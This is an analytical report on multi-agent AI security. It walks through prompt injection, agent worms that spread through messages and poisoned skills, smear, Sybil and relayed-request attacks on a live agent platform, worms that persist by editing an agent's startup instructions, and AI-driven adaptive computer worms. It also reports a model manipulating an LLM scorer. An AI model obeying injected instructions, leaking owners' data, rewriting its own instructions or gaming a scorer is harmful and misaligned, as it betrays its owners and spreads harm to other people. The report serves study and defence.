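# Interacting AI systems and cybersecurity: compounding risks and defences built for slow change

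## What are the risks, and how can AI systems act on one another?

Multi-agent security is the study of security threats that interactions between AI agents create or make worse. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out steps, using tools such as email, a browser or a command line. Agents now pass messages to one another, write code that other agents install, and both carry out cyberattacks and defend against them. The worry is that a problem in one system could spread to many others faster than people are used to repairing software.

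### Flaws, fixes and agents

All software contains mistakes, or bugs, and most of them never cause trouble. The security technologist Bruce Schneier wrote in *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021) that a modern application usually has hundreds if not thousands of bugs. A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can trigger on purpose and benefit from. An exploit is a working way to do that, and a patch is an update that removes the vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers use before a patch exists. A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine.

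A single vulnerability can give attackers access to far more than the system that contains it. In 2017 attackers, whom Schneier identifies as the Chinese military, broke into the US credit bureau Equifax through a flaw in Apache Struts, software used by the company's online complaints portal. From the portal they moved to other parts of the network, found usernames and passwords there, and over four months downloaded personal data on 147 million people.

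Agents add a new kind of weakness. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent as a loop in which the model plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and repeats. Much of what it observes is text that strangers wrote. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, which means putting text where a model will read it so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV, which a recruiter's AI system then obeys.

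To extend the example, suppose a firm's agent opens each application, scores it and emails a shortlist to managers. One candidate hides an instruction in white text on a white page, and the agent follows it and approves the application. This is prompt injection, and it works without any program crashing or misbehaving in the ordinary sense. Another candidate sends a CV doctored to trigger a bug in the software that opens the documents. The bug is a vulnerability and the CV is an exploit. If the software's maker has no fix yet, the vulnerability is a zero-day. Once there is a patch, the firm remains exposed until somebody installs it. If code in the CV then copies itself to other computers in the office, that code is a worm. If the white text tells the agent to attach the same CV to every email it sends, agents at other firms may read it and do the same, which makes it an agent worm.

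Only some of these problems can be patched. SQL injection, which is nearly thirty years old, lets an attacker slip commands to a database through an input such as a web form. Programmers can prevent it because a database can keep commands and data apart. David C explains that a language model makes no such distinction, because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. Developers can train a model to discount instructions inside a CV, or mark the CV as data, and both make an attack less likely to work. David C doubts that anything will eliminate the risk, and advises firms to limit what the agent can do once someone has fooled it.

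### Three kinds of interaction

AI systems can exchange messages, attack one another, or merely share components. A defence that works in one of these cases may be useless in the others.

Reid and colleagues define messages broadly, to include any channel through which one agent affects another, such as a folder that both read and write. This matters because few companies connect their agents deliberately. The firms that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 mostly ran agents separately, or in a chain where one passes a query to the next. Coding tools were an exception, because they start worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel. Otherwise, agents tended to interact by accident, in a shared document, calendar or codebase, and consumers' personal agents were beginning to appear as "users" of companies' customer services. Presumably few people monitor these interactions, since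 nobody designed them.

Attacking and defending systems affect each other even without deliberate communication. The attacker changes its method, the defender adjusts its detector, and each adjustment changes what works for the other side. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) give a small example from finance in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on cooperation among AI systems. They cite work by Wang and Wellman on spoofing, a way of misleading other traders in a market. A spoofer could keep adapting to evade better detectors, but each evasion made the spoofing less effective, much as a spammer can get past a filter by spelling words so strangely that the message becomes less persuasive. Hammond and colleagues add that a more sophisticated spoofer might evade detection without losing effectiveness.

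Two systems can also be linked without any contact between them, because they share the same weaknesses. Training a leading model costs so much that few companies do it, and Hammond and colleagues expect many agents to run on a small number of similar models with overlapping training data. Reid and colleagues make the same point about copies of a single agent, which all repeat the same flaw, whereas human workers think independently. Ordinary software already had this problem. In 2021, a serious flaw was found in Log4j, a component of a great many programs. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a briefing from the think tank IAPS, uses it to illustrate how millions of systems can be at risk overnight.

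### The formal definitions

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, May 2025) formally defines a multi-agent system as a network of at least two autonomous AI agents that make decisions independently and interact, either by communicating directly or by changing a shared environment. The agents may hold private information. They typically have varying degrees of autonomy, can pursue their own goals or goals delegated to them, and can adapt to their surroundings and to each other.

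Multi-agent security is then the study of security challenges in such systems. The definition takes in:

- threats that emerge or grow through the agents' interactions
- ways of preventing, detecting and governing those threats
- the trade-offs between security, performance and coordination
- the design of protocols and environments in which agents can cooperate safely
- the points where agents deal with people and institutions

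The conditions qualified by "may" and "typically" are optional, so the only firm requirements are that the systems make independent decisions and interact with each other. Agents that exchange messages clearly meet both requirements, as do attackers and defenders, who keep changing the network they are fighting over. Two agents that merely run on the same model are a bad fit, because neither acts on the other. I think most security people would still include them, since an attacker who has learned to fool one can probably fool both.

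Schroeder de Witt also distinguishes these systems from older networks of programs, which exchange data in rigid formats. Agents often use free-form language, which lets them handle tasks nobody planned for but also leaves room for covert coordination that would never come up when checking fixed formats.

### Risks that add and risks that multiply

A compounding risk is one that grows because one failure or advance makes the next more likely, faster or larger.

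An attacker who hijacks two agents an hour will have hijacked 20 after ten hours. If the attacker instead hijacks only one agent, but each hijacked agent hijacks two others in the following hour before its owner cleans it up, the attack spreads much faster. There are 2 new victims in the first hour, 4 in the second and 1,024 in the tenth, which brings the total to 2,047. After twenty hours, the first method has reached 40 agents and the second about two million, if there are that many to hijack.

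Multiplication also helps defenders. A filter that stops half of the patient attacker's attempts halves the number of victims. If a filter stops slightly more than half of the spreading attack's attempts, each hijacked agent hijacks 0.9 others on average instead of two. The outbreak then ends after about ten victims, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on adds up to 10. Whether an outbreak dies out depends almost entirely on whether that average is below one.

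The effects of separate advances multiply in the same way. If attackers find twice as many flaws, turn twice the share of them into exploits, and aim each exploit at twice as many targets, the number of attacks rises eightfold.

Errors can compound without an attacker. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and tested after each rewrite whether the model could still answer factual questions about the original. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. That is an average loss of about 6% of the remaining accuracy per rewrite, which an editor checking a single rewrite might well let through. Current models would presumably lose less per rewrite, but any steady loss adds up over a long enough chain.

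Correlated failure happens when many systems fail together because they share a model, a tool or a piece of code. Imagine 100 firms, each with a 1% chance of a serious breach in any given year. If the chances are independent, there is an average of one breach a year, and a year with 100 breaches is too unlikely to plan for. If the firms all depend on one component, and the 1% is the chance that attackers break it, the average is still one breach a year, but all 100 firms are breached together in about one year out of 100, and none are breached in the other years. This is much worse for anyone who has to send help, because every firm needs it at once.

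### From a warning to a field

Schneier's 2021 essay, published by Harvard's Belfer Center, was an early warning about these risks. Schneier used "hacking" broadly, to mean any clever use of a system's rules against their purpose, and wrote at length about the tax code. News reports picked up the essay's line about a future of "AI systems hacking other AI systems" with humans as collateral damage, but Schneier had immediately admitted that this was maybe a bit of hyperbole.

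Schneier (2021) observed in the *Wired* article *Hackers Used to Be Humans. Soon, AIs Will Hack Humanity* that society developed its ways of dealing with hacks when people did the hacking, at human speed, scale and scope. Schneier expected AI to favour defenders eventually, because software makers could use it to find and fix flaws before release. The transition would be dangerous because so much old code would still be in use. The article's companion paper, the Belfer Center's *Exploring a World of AI Hackers*, said that patching this code would be "difficult or impossible".

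Route Fifty's *When artificial intelligence learns to attack us*, a news report on the essay, quoted Schneier as saying that fully autonomous AI cyberattacks were years away. About four and a half years later, in October 2025, Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025) wrote in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* that AI agents were now hacking computers and improving at every phase of an attack. By July 2026, according to *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) on the blog Schneier on Security, most current AI systems, not just the best ones, could carry out cyberattacks automatically, although they all did better when skilled people used them.

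Researchers meanwhile made interactions between AI systems a separate field of study. Schroeder de Witt, Milani and colleagues organised the first Multi-Agent Security Workshop, titled *Multi-Agent Security: Security as Key to AI Safety*, at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in New Orleans on 16 December 2023. In the call for papers, Mehta (2023) complained that specialists in cybersecurity, AI and policy had few places to exchange ideas. Hammond (2023) gave a keynote at the workshop, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, that previewed the Cooperative AI Foundation's February 2025 report of the same name.

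That report, with 44 authors, sorts failures among agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and names seven factors that make them more likely, including multi-agent security. Under that heading, Hammond and colleagues list swarm attacks, in which many weak agents together do what one could not; attacks that combine agents with different abilities; large-scale manipulation of people; attacks on the agents themselves; cascading breaches; and undetectable threats. They also said that, as far as they knew, developers of leading models tested the security of each system only on its own. Schroeder de Witt helped organise the workshop, co-wrote the report and then wrote the definitions, so agreement among the three provides little independent confirmation.

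### Two claims to test

The first claim is that interaction creates risks that single systems do not have. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), an earlier study from the institute behind the Australian report, argues that a collection of safe agents is not necessarily safe. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) also treats the new risks as something that cannot be reduced to the flaws of single agents.

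The weaker reading of this is that interaction spreads or enlarges failures that a lone agent could also suffer, so perfecting each agent would solve the problem. The stronger reading is that harm can arise even when every agent works as intended. Reid and colleagues think the weaker reading fits many, but not all, of the failures they examine.

Early experiments leave room for doubt about the claim that agents that are safe individually can be dangerous together. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Jones and colleagues split harmful tasks between a capable model that refuses dangerous requests and a weaker model that is less likely to refuse. When the task was to generate vulnerable code, single models succeeded less than 3% of the time, while the pair succeeded 43% of the time. Testing either model alone would have missed this. But the researchers had jailbroken the weaker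 model, or bypassed its safeguards, so the agents were not all safe to begin with.

In another experiment, Hammond and colleagues trained a small model on 120 invented documents that mentioned prompt injection, then asked it to write film reviews that would score as highly as possible. Without being asked to, the model tried to manipulate the scorer in 4% of cases when told that the scorer was another language model, but never when told that humans would do the scoring. A test with only human judges would therefore have missed the behaviour. However, the model had just been trained on documents that mentioned the technique. Hammond and colleagues also suggest that well-designed groups of agents might be more robust than single agents, with some watching for breaches and stopping their spread.

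The second claim is that security practices suited to slow trends fail under fast ones. Adkins and colleagues write that defenders have long assumed they have time to patch after a vulnerability becomes known, or that keeping the details quiet will hold attackers off, and that "this is no longer the case". Schneier and Barath Raghavan expect the damage to be uneven, because some technologies get patches much later than others; the Berkman Klein Center (2026) quotes them as foreseeing "a few years of constant hacks" while software companies catch up. A firm that takes a month to install a patch is in little danger if attackers need a year to write the exploit, but in considerable danger if they need a day. Testing the claim therefore means comparing how long each practice takes with how long attackers now leave for it.

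## How can one hijacked agent hijack others?

A malicious instruction can spread from agent to agent because agents normally read other agents' messages as part of their work, have access to data and tools, and can write to other agents. An agent that didn't read these messages would never receive the instruction, one without access to data and tools could do little harm with it, and one that couldn't write to other agents couldn't pass it on. An agent with none of these abilities would be safe from this kind of attack but nearly useless on a network.

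### Why an instruction can travel

Suppose two companies each have an agent that arranges meetings, and an attacker has hijacked the first one. The hijacked agent sends the second a message about a meeting, with an instruction mixed in. The second agent has to read the message to do its job. If it follows the instruction, it does so with all the access its owner gave it, and might look up and leak the owner's private contacts. If the instruction includes forwarding the message, the second agent then sends it to a third company's agent, which receives it from a regular business partner rather than a stranger.

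That last request turns a prompt injection into an agent worm. Older worms copied themselves by exploiting vulnerabilities in software. In Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026), the weakness is instead in how agents behave: they follow instructions from other agents and forward messages, and a worm needs nothing more. (The adaptive worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) is different, because it uses a language model to break into machines.)

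Data-integrity rules usually focus more on who can change a file than on who can read it. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), a study of worms that cross between agent platforms, found that reading a file can be more dangerous than changing it when a language model does the reading. This makes sense if hostile text can take effect as soon as the model reads it.

The conditions for a worm are common, at least in academic designs. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a security review of 15 such designs for AI trading systems, found that ten pass free text between agents with different roles.

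Researchers first showed in 2024 that such worms could work. In March, Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Ron Bitton published Morris II, which targeted email assistants that search old messages before writing a reply. When an assistant retrieved the poisoned email, it leaked data and forwarded the same text to the next assistant. Later that year, Lee and Tiwari demonstrated Prompt Infection, which spread among agents within one system "much like a computer virus" (quoted in Sharma, Kulkarni and colleagues, *Towards Unifying Quantitative Security Benchmarking for Multi Agent Systems*, 2025). Both were proofs of concept. Morris II, for instance, ran on simplified assistants in a test environment, so it remained unclear whether anything similar would happen among agents in real use.

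### Four attacks on a live network

In April 2026 Microsoft Research reported a series of attacks on an internal platform with more than 100 agents, each acting for a person. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and several variants of GPT-5, and a timer activated each one every few minutes, so they kept running without anyone prompting them. They could post in a public forum, send direct messages, schedule meetings, pay each other and trade goods. As basic protections, the platform cut off agents with poor ratings from certain tools and made every agent wait 30 minutes between posts. By the time of the attacks, the agents had accumulated weeks of conversations and built reputations.

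The first attack was a worm. The researchers sent one agent a single message disguised as a game. Each of the six agents in the test group disclosed private data, chose another agent from the directory and forwarded the message. After six hops, the message returned to the first agent and began another round. It circulated for over twelve minutes and stopped only when the agents reached their action limits. By then it had used more than 100 calls to language models, which the victims' owners paid for.

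Six agents is a small group. Even if each agent had only a 61% chance of complying, all six would comply about one time in 20. *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft article published a week after the original report, also overstated the result, stating that single messages had spread through more than 100 agents. In the original report, the worm reached six agents, and 100 is the approximate size of the platform and the number of model calls.

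The second attack was a smear campaign. The attacker manipulated one agent into posting a false claim that another agent was behaving suspiciously, and nudged a few others to upvote and comment on it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents. The agent that posted the claim wrote 108 of them, and the other 41 agents averaged fewer than five each. Agents that the attacker had never contacted made up supporting details. One agent called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" and received more downvotes than upvotes. The owner of the agent that posted the claim had neither written nor approved the post, and nothing in the thread pointed to the attacker.

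The third attack was a version of a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many. The researchers registered three fake agents with official-sounding names. Each wrote to the victim about the same invented audit and named the other two as people who could confirm it, so an agent that tried to check the story would be asking the attacker. One victim heard from all three within eight seconds and named five agents it had exchanged messages with, adding timestamps and a summary of each conversation. Another ran a function that added the attacker's text to its own standing instructions. Some agents refused, including one that replied that "a chorus is not a credential". Microsoft Research reports that "many" complied, but gives no rate.

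In the fourth attack, the attacker reached the target only through a go-between agent, which it asked to befriend the target as a kind of onboarding helper and report back. The go-between wrote its own, much friendlier request and expanded it into a questionnaire, rather than forwarding the original. Over five messages, the target disclosed its owner's disability accommodation, medical schedule, preferred pharmacy and emergency contact, and the go-between passed all of it on. Nothing the target could see contained any trace of the attacker, so a filter that looks for copies of a known malicious message would have found none.

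Elsewhere on the platform, agents forwarded fake security alerts to their owners, so the attacks also reached people the attacker had never written to.

### The agents that resisted

A small number of agents became more careful without anyone telling them to. One began posting frequent warnings about suspicious content, although its standing instructions contained only a generic line about protecting its owner's private data. Another, prompted by the forum's discussion of the attacks, wrote a privacy manifesto that became one of the top posts. Other agents later echoed the manifesto's wording when they refused attacks that had worked before. New agents picked up the same habits before anyone had attacked them.

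This is encouraging because the channels that carry an attack can also carry a defence. It also cost nothing and needed no central control. But Microsoft Research did not measure how much the habits reduced the success of later attacks, and it is unclear whether agents can tell a good warning from a bad one. The smear campaign was itself a security warning, and the agents that joined in presumably looked responsible to each other. A forum where agents readily adopt each other's norms would help whoever writes the most persuasive post, and that might well be an attacker.

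### Would testing one agent have found these failures?

Microsoft Research says that testing agents in isolation cannot reproduce any of these attacks, which seems too strong. A tester could send the worm's message to a single agent and see whether it handed over the data and tried to forward the message, or could pose as all three fake auditors to one agent. Such tests would miss the endless loop and the bill for it, but they would reveal the underlying weakness. Both cases fit the weaker of the two readings of the claim about interaction, that it enlarges failures a lone agent could also suffer.

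The other two attacks are better evidence for the stronger reading. The smear campaign needed many participants, because the votes made the post visible and the comments supplied the false evidence. In the relayed request, the go-between introduced itself to another agent and asked how it could be useful, which would look helpful in almost any test. A test of the target alone could catch its willingness to share medical details, but the go-between's behaviour is much harder to object to without knowing who had asked for the information. Only someone who could trace the messages across the whole network would have seen the attack.

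In *SoK*, a review of 197 works on the security of agent networks, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) sort such failures by what happens when the interaction is removed. Some failures remain much the same, some become smaller or rarer, and some disappear because they exist only when several agents' contributions combine. Others, such as collusion, cannot be defined for a single agent. To tell which kind a failure is, researchers need to compare the attack on the full network with the same attack on one agent, or on the same network with a link cut.

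Few studies test whether the network itself makes an attack worse. Yang and colleagues found 21 evaluations of attacks where a comparison with a single agent would be meaningful, but only six made it. Of 36 evaluations of failures with no single-agent equivalent, 12 varied the relationship in question. (The review counted 44 works in all, so some belong to both groups.) The rest show that attacks on networks succeed, but not that the network made them worse. The same is true of the Microsoft test, a set of case studies with no control group. *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks*, a study in the review, offers a cleaner example. It split harmful requests into fragments and tested them both separately and together, so any difference had to come from combining them.

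Sharma and colleagues describe another way that tests of single agents can mislead. Companies often have one agent check another's work, and they count on the checker to make different mistakes. If an attack spreads from the worker to the checker, the checker can approve the worker's harmful actions. This can happen even though each agent may have passed its own tests, because the safety of the pair depended on the two agents failing independently.

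### A worm that survives a restart

Microsoft's worm ended when the agents ran out of permitted actions. A worm could persist by leaving something behind in each agent it infects. In *ClawWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) built one that does this in OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent which they say has more than 40,000 active copies. People run OpenClaw on their own computers and connect it to chat apps such as WhatsApp and Slack. Whenever an OpenClaw agent starts, it reads a set of plain-text files of instructions. The worm gets the agent to add a few lines to one of these files. From then on, the agent runs the attacker's task at every start and passes the worm on in its normal conversations.

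The first version of the study, from March 2026, reported that the attack succeeded in 64.5% of 1,800 trials with four language models. The latest version renames the worm AgentWorm, adds a fifth model and reports 63% over 2,250 trials. The attack succeeded in 56% of trials with the added model, which accounts for the entire drop.

A trial counted as a success only if the worm wrote itself into the file, ran its task after a restart and spread during an ordinary conversation. The researchers scripted the first infection and left the rest to the agents. An infected agent could try up to three times to persuade its target, with up to eight exchanges each time.

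| Model | Success on first attempt | Success within three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 62% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 48% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 46% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 22% | 40% |

Repeated attempts succeed more often than a single one, but a model that refuses once seems fairly likely to refuse again. With GLM-5, the success rate was 48% for one attempt and 56% over three. If the model had decided afresh each time, three attempts would have brought the total to about 86%.

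The worm's success also depended on how it arrived. It could come as a direct message, a link to a web page, or a "skill", which is an add-on that agents install from a public marketplace. Skills worked 82% of the time, compared with 55% for direct messages and 51% for web pages. A poisoned skill worked on four of the five models in roughly nine trials out of ten, including two that resisted the other routes fairly well. Perhaps installing an add-on and following its set-up steps looks too routine to make the models cautious.

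Zhang and colleagues restarted infected agents five times in each of 90 trials, and no agent removed the worm from the file. Some agents spread the worm without running its task. With Kimi-K2.5, the worm got into the file 65% of the time and spread onwards 55% of the time, but it ran its task only 48% of the time, because the model often blocked the suspicious command. An owner who looked only for harmful commands would have missed some of these infected agents.

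The worm also travelled along chains of agents, which the researchers followed for up to five hops. It travelled 4.8 hops on average through skills and 3.0 through direct messages. A skill is a file, so every victim gets an exact copy, but agents rewrote the direct messages they passed on, and each rewriting made the instruction vaguer and less authoritative. This loss of detail, which Hammond and colleagues also measured in repeatedly rewritten news articles, helps defenders. Sharma and colleagues warn that rewording can also help attackers, since it may turn an instruction into something a simple filter no longer recognises.

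The researchers adapted the worm to Hermes Agent, a separately developed program with a similar structure to OpenClaw. It succeeded in 57% of 60 trials with Minimax-M2.5, while the comparable figure for OpenClaw was 91%. Hermes scans add-ons before installing them, and the scanner blocked the original worm every time, but the researchers got past it by rewriting the worm.

A sandbox, an isolated space where an agent's changes to files disappear at the end of a session, stopped AgentWorm completely. Written warnings in the agent's instructions did less, and even the strictest reduced the worm's success rate only from 65% to 37%. Blocking commands stopped the worm's task but did not stop it from spreading. OpenClaw comes with a sandbox, but none of the 50 real set-ups that Zhang and colleagues found on the code-sharing site GitHub had it switched on. The sandbox worked because AgentWorm depends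 on changing a file. A sandbox of this kind would probably have made no difference to Microsoft's worm, which changed no files and used only messages and data that its victims had permission to use.

In these laboratory tests, all the agents ran on one computer and communicated through a simulated chat channel. There was no human traffic to distract them and no owner to question why an agent was trying to edit its own instructions. Zhang and colleagues expect a real outbreak to spread more slowly and succeed less often at each hop.

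### When does an outbreak grow?

A simple model shows how much a lower success rate would help. Suppose each hijacked agent contacts *k* new agents, and each contact succeeds with probability *p*. Each hijacked agent then hijacks *kp* others on average. As before, the attack grows if *kp* is above 1. If *kp* is below 1, the attack dies out after hijacking an average of 1/(1 − *kp*) agents, including the first.

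With *p* = 0.63, the figure from the AgentWorm study, *kp* is about 1.9 if each agent contacts three others, and the total after ten rounds is over 1,200 agents. If each contacts only one, *kp* is 0.63, and the attack dies out after about 2.7 agents. The table repeats the calculation for the most and least resistant models in the study.

| Chance of success per contact | One contact | Two contacts | Three contacts |
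|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 (Kimi-K2.5) | 0.40: about 1.7 agents in all | 0.80: about 5 in all | 1.20: grows |
| 0.63 (average) | 0.63: about 2.7 in all | 1.26: grows | 1.89: grows |
| 0.84 (Minimax-M2.5) | 0.84: about 6 in all | 1.68: grows | 2.52: grows |

These inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured how many new agents a typical agent contacts, and the success rates come from a laboratory. The 63% counts only trials in which the worm also ran its harmful task, which it doesn't need to do to spread. Averaged over the five models, the worm reached the spreading stage in 73% of trials. Noise, human attention and stricter settings would lower the real figure, perhaps by a lot.

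Still, the model explains why Microsoft's worm neither grew nor died out. Each agent forwarded the message to one other agent, and each recipient complied, so *k* and *p* were both 1 and a single live copy kept circulating. Had each agent forwarded it to two others, the message would have saturated the test group within a few hops. Microsoft Research's recommendations include limiting how often agents can relay a message, which would have ended the loop even though every agent complied.

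An outbreak can die out by chance while few agents are infected. If each infected agent contacts three others and has a 63% chance of infecting each one, about 7% of outbreaks would end this way, mostly because the first agent or two failed to infect anyone. This offers little protection, since an attacker can start again.

A slow worm can do as well as a fast one if nobody checks the agents it infects, because its spread depends on how many contacts each agent makes over the whole time it stays hijacked. Zhang and colleagues projected the spread of a worm among 40,000 agents, assuming that each contacts five others per round and that cleaned agents can be infected again. When owners cleaned up 5% of the infected agents each round, the worm settled at 95–97% of the population. When they cleaned up half, it settled at 37–58%, depending on the model. The average worm died out only when this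 heavier clean-up was combined with a single contact per round. At the 5% rate, an agent stays infected for about 20 rounds, so even one new contact per round gives the worm about 20 chances to spread.

The average number of contacts can also be misleading, because some agents have many more contacts than others. If 99 of 100 agents deal only with one shared booking agent, the average is just under two. But a worm that reaches the booking agent can try to infect all the others, and at a 63% success rate it would infect about 62 of them in one round. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* notes that in large networks where a few hubs have a great many links, the success rate a worm needs in order to spread falls towards zero. Agents that serve many customers are such hubs, so checking them first would be the obvious use of a limited security budget.

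An agent may also become more likely to be hijacked as a worm spreads, because it then receives messages from several infected peers. In Sharma and colleagues' formula, an agent with a 40% chance of falling for each message has a 78% chance of falling for at least one of three. The formula treats the messages as independent, but the AgentWorm retries suggest that similar messages, at least, are not. The true figure is probably between 40% and 78%.

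### Do stronger models solve the problem?

One objection is that these worms depend on prompt injection, and models are getting better at resisting it. Huang and colleagues report that in Microsoft's earlier tests of a simulated marketplace, prompt injection worked well against smaller models such as GPT-4o, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was "nearly immune". Developers also now train models to resist these attacks. OpenAI built GPT-Red, a model that invents attacks on other models, and used it in training GPT-5.6 Sol, which it credits with six times fewer failures on its hardest benchmark for direct prompt injection.

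Huang and colleagues reply that the advantage did not hold up at network scale, where even GPT-5 struggled. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the two tests used different models and different attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was not on the network, which mixed GPT-5 variants with GPT-4o, a model that had already done badly in the marketplace. Microsoft Research doesn't say which models the worm's six victims were using. Claude Sonnet 4.5 might have refused to forward the worm, and much of what looked like a network effect may have come from older models. To settle this, someone would have to run the same models against the same attacks in both settings.

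A better reason to doubt that stronger models will be enough is that models may have learned to resist only familiar attacks. Huang and colleagues had two copies of GPT-5.1 negotiate over coffee beans that cost the seller $4 each and were worth $8 to the buyer. In 1,000 rounds without special tactics, every deal benefited both sides. They then gave the buyer tactics from a pool of about 30,000, generated from random-seeming Wikipedia articles. One tactic was to cite invented treaties that capped the price. The seller now accepted a loss in some rounds. Few people would fall for such stories, which may be why they rarely appear in safety training.

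A worm also need not look like an attack. *Mind Viruses* (2026) repeatedly varied messages and selected those that spread best through ordinary exchanges between agents, without using advanced injection techniques. For each of four actions, including deleting a user's files, it found messages that made agents take the action and pass the message on. This worked on both models tested, though the tests covered only two hops at a time. GPT-Red has also found self-replicating injections, which OpenAI disclosed on 25 September 2026, according to *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026). In simulations, agents copied the injected text into their own emails and files. OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulations and plans to train future models not to reproduce such text.

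Even so, stronger models should help a great deal. If a sixfold improvement on a benchmark carried over to worms, which it might not, the average success rate would fall from 63% to about 10%. Under the spread model, a hijacked agent would then need about ten new contacts, rather than two, to keep an outbreak growing. That might be plenty of protection for two companies' scheduling agents, but it would not stop an outbreak from spreading through an agent that writes to hundreds of customers a day.

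Resistant agents also protect the others, much as vaccinated people do. In the example with three contacts and a 63% success rate, an outbreak dies out if slightly under half of the agents are immune, because too many of the worm's messages reach agents they can't hijack. With ten contacts, about 84% would have to be immune. A network that mixes the latest models with cheap or neglected ones could therefore be safe while its agents rarely talk to each other but become unsafe as they talk more, even if no agent becomes easier to hijack.

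## What changes when malware can plan a separate attack on each machine?

An adaptive worm uses a language model to plan a separate attack on each machine. It can break into ordinary computers, whereas an agent worm can only spread among agents that follow its instructions. No single patch can stop an adaptive worm, because it doesn't depend on any particular flaw. It also spreads far more slowly than earlier worms, because planning each attack takes time.

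### Fixed and generated attacks

A traditional worm carries a set of exploits its author chose in advance. WannaCry, which encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems in 2017 and disrupted Britain's National Health Service, relied on a single flaw in Windows. A patch had existed for months, and the exploit did not work on patched machines.

Exploits as good as WannaCry's are rare. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, call them "elite exploits". They let a worm spread without anyone clicking on anything, give the attacker extensive control, and work against widely used software. The US National Security Agency developed the ones WannaCry used, and a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked them in April 2017. Within two months, both WannaCry and a second worm, NotPetya, had used them. Halstead and Righetti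 estimate the damage at about $1 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya. Individual hackers regularly launched large worms between 1998 and 2005, but security has since improved. Halstead and Righetti argue that the main obstacle to another such worm is now the difficulty of developing an elite exploit.

An adaptive worm can spread through ordinary weaknesses. Suppose an office has an unpatched file server, a camera that still uses its factory password, and a website with a badly written login form. A traditional worm built to exploit the file server's flaw can take over only that machine, or none if the server has been patched. An adaptive worm examines each machine, tries an attack that seems likely to work, and tries another if that fails. It might take over all three machines, or the other two if the file server has been patched.

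In practice the two types overlap. A traditional worm can carry many exploits and a list of common passwords. An adaptive worm still contains plenty of fixed code, including tools for copying itself and reference material for the model. The model chooses among these, adapts them to each machine, and writes whatever is missing.

### The 33-machine experiment

Jonas Guan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, built such a worm and described it in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* in June 2026. They released it on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, which stood in for a company's servers, workstations and smaller devices such as cameras. Each machine had at least one planted flaw. Some were documented vulnerabilities, including those behind WannaCry and the Equifax breach, and others were general weaknesses, such as default passwords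 and badly configured services.

In each of 15 trials, the worm started on a single machine with no information about the network and ran for seven days without human help. The researchers used a model that anyone could download, small enough to run on a single GPU (the type of chip that runs most AI models), and gave it no extra training.

| Stage | Average per run | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
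| Identified the planted flaw | 31.3 | 82% of attempts |
| Took full control of the machine | 23.1 | 44% of attempts |
| Started a working copy there | 20.4 | 88% of machines taken over |

The worm copied itself to about 62% of the network. Copies made further copies for about five generations on average, and for seven in two of the runs. The study also reports that the worm took over 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 machines is 70%. The higher figure appears to be the share of identified flaws that the worm exploited.

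The worm's individual attacks were clumsy, and in two-thirds of the failed takeovers it chose the right approach but wrote faulty code or misused a tool. It made up for these failures by trying again from other machines. At a 44% success rate, 23 takeovers in a run would take around 50 attempts, or seven or eight a day. The worm's copies also divided up the targets and shared any passwords they found, so breaking into one machine could make it easier to break into the next. This is a compounding risk from cooperation between agents, although here all the agents belonged to the attacker.

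The best evidence that the worm adapted is that it did about as well without a published exploit. Averaged across machines, it exploited 52% of the documented vulnerabilities and 55% of the general weaknesses, for which the model had to work out an attack from what it could detect about the machine.

Running a traditional worm with many ready-made exploits on the same network would have shown how much the planning added. Eleven of the planted flaws are in the US cybersecurity agency CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. A worm with exploits for these might have captured a fair number of machines, and much faster than malware that plans each attack. Guan and colleagues argue, plausibly, that such a worm would need a great deal of engineering and would cope badly with weaknesses peculiar to one machine.

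Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training. The worm gained full control of them in 41 of 67 attempts. The researchers had supplied public advisories for it to look up, so it did not discover these flaws itself. For two of the three, a single document with published exploit instructions was enough. But an attacker could update a worm's reference library the same way, without retraining the model or rewriting the worm, and use a new flaw while organisations were still installing the patch.

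### Who pays for the attack, and who can switch it off?

Traditional worms cost attackers almost nothing per additional victim, because copying a program is free. Tailored attacks were expensive because a skilled person had to study each target, so attackers reserved them for valuable targets. A language model can study the targets instead, but someone has to pay for the computing. If the attacker rents a commercial model, each new victim adds to the attacker's costs.

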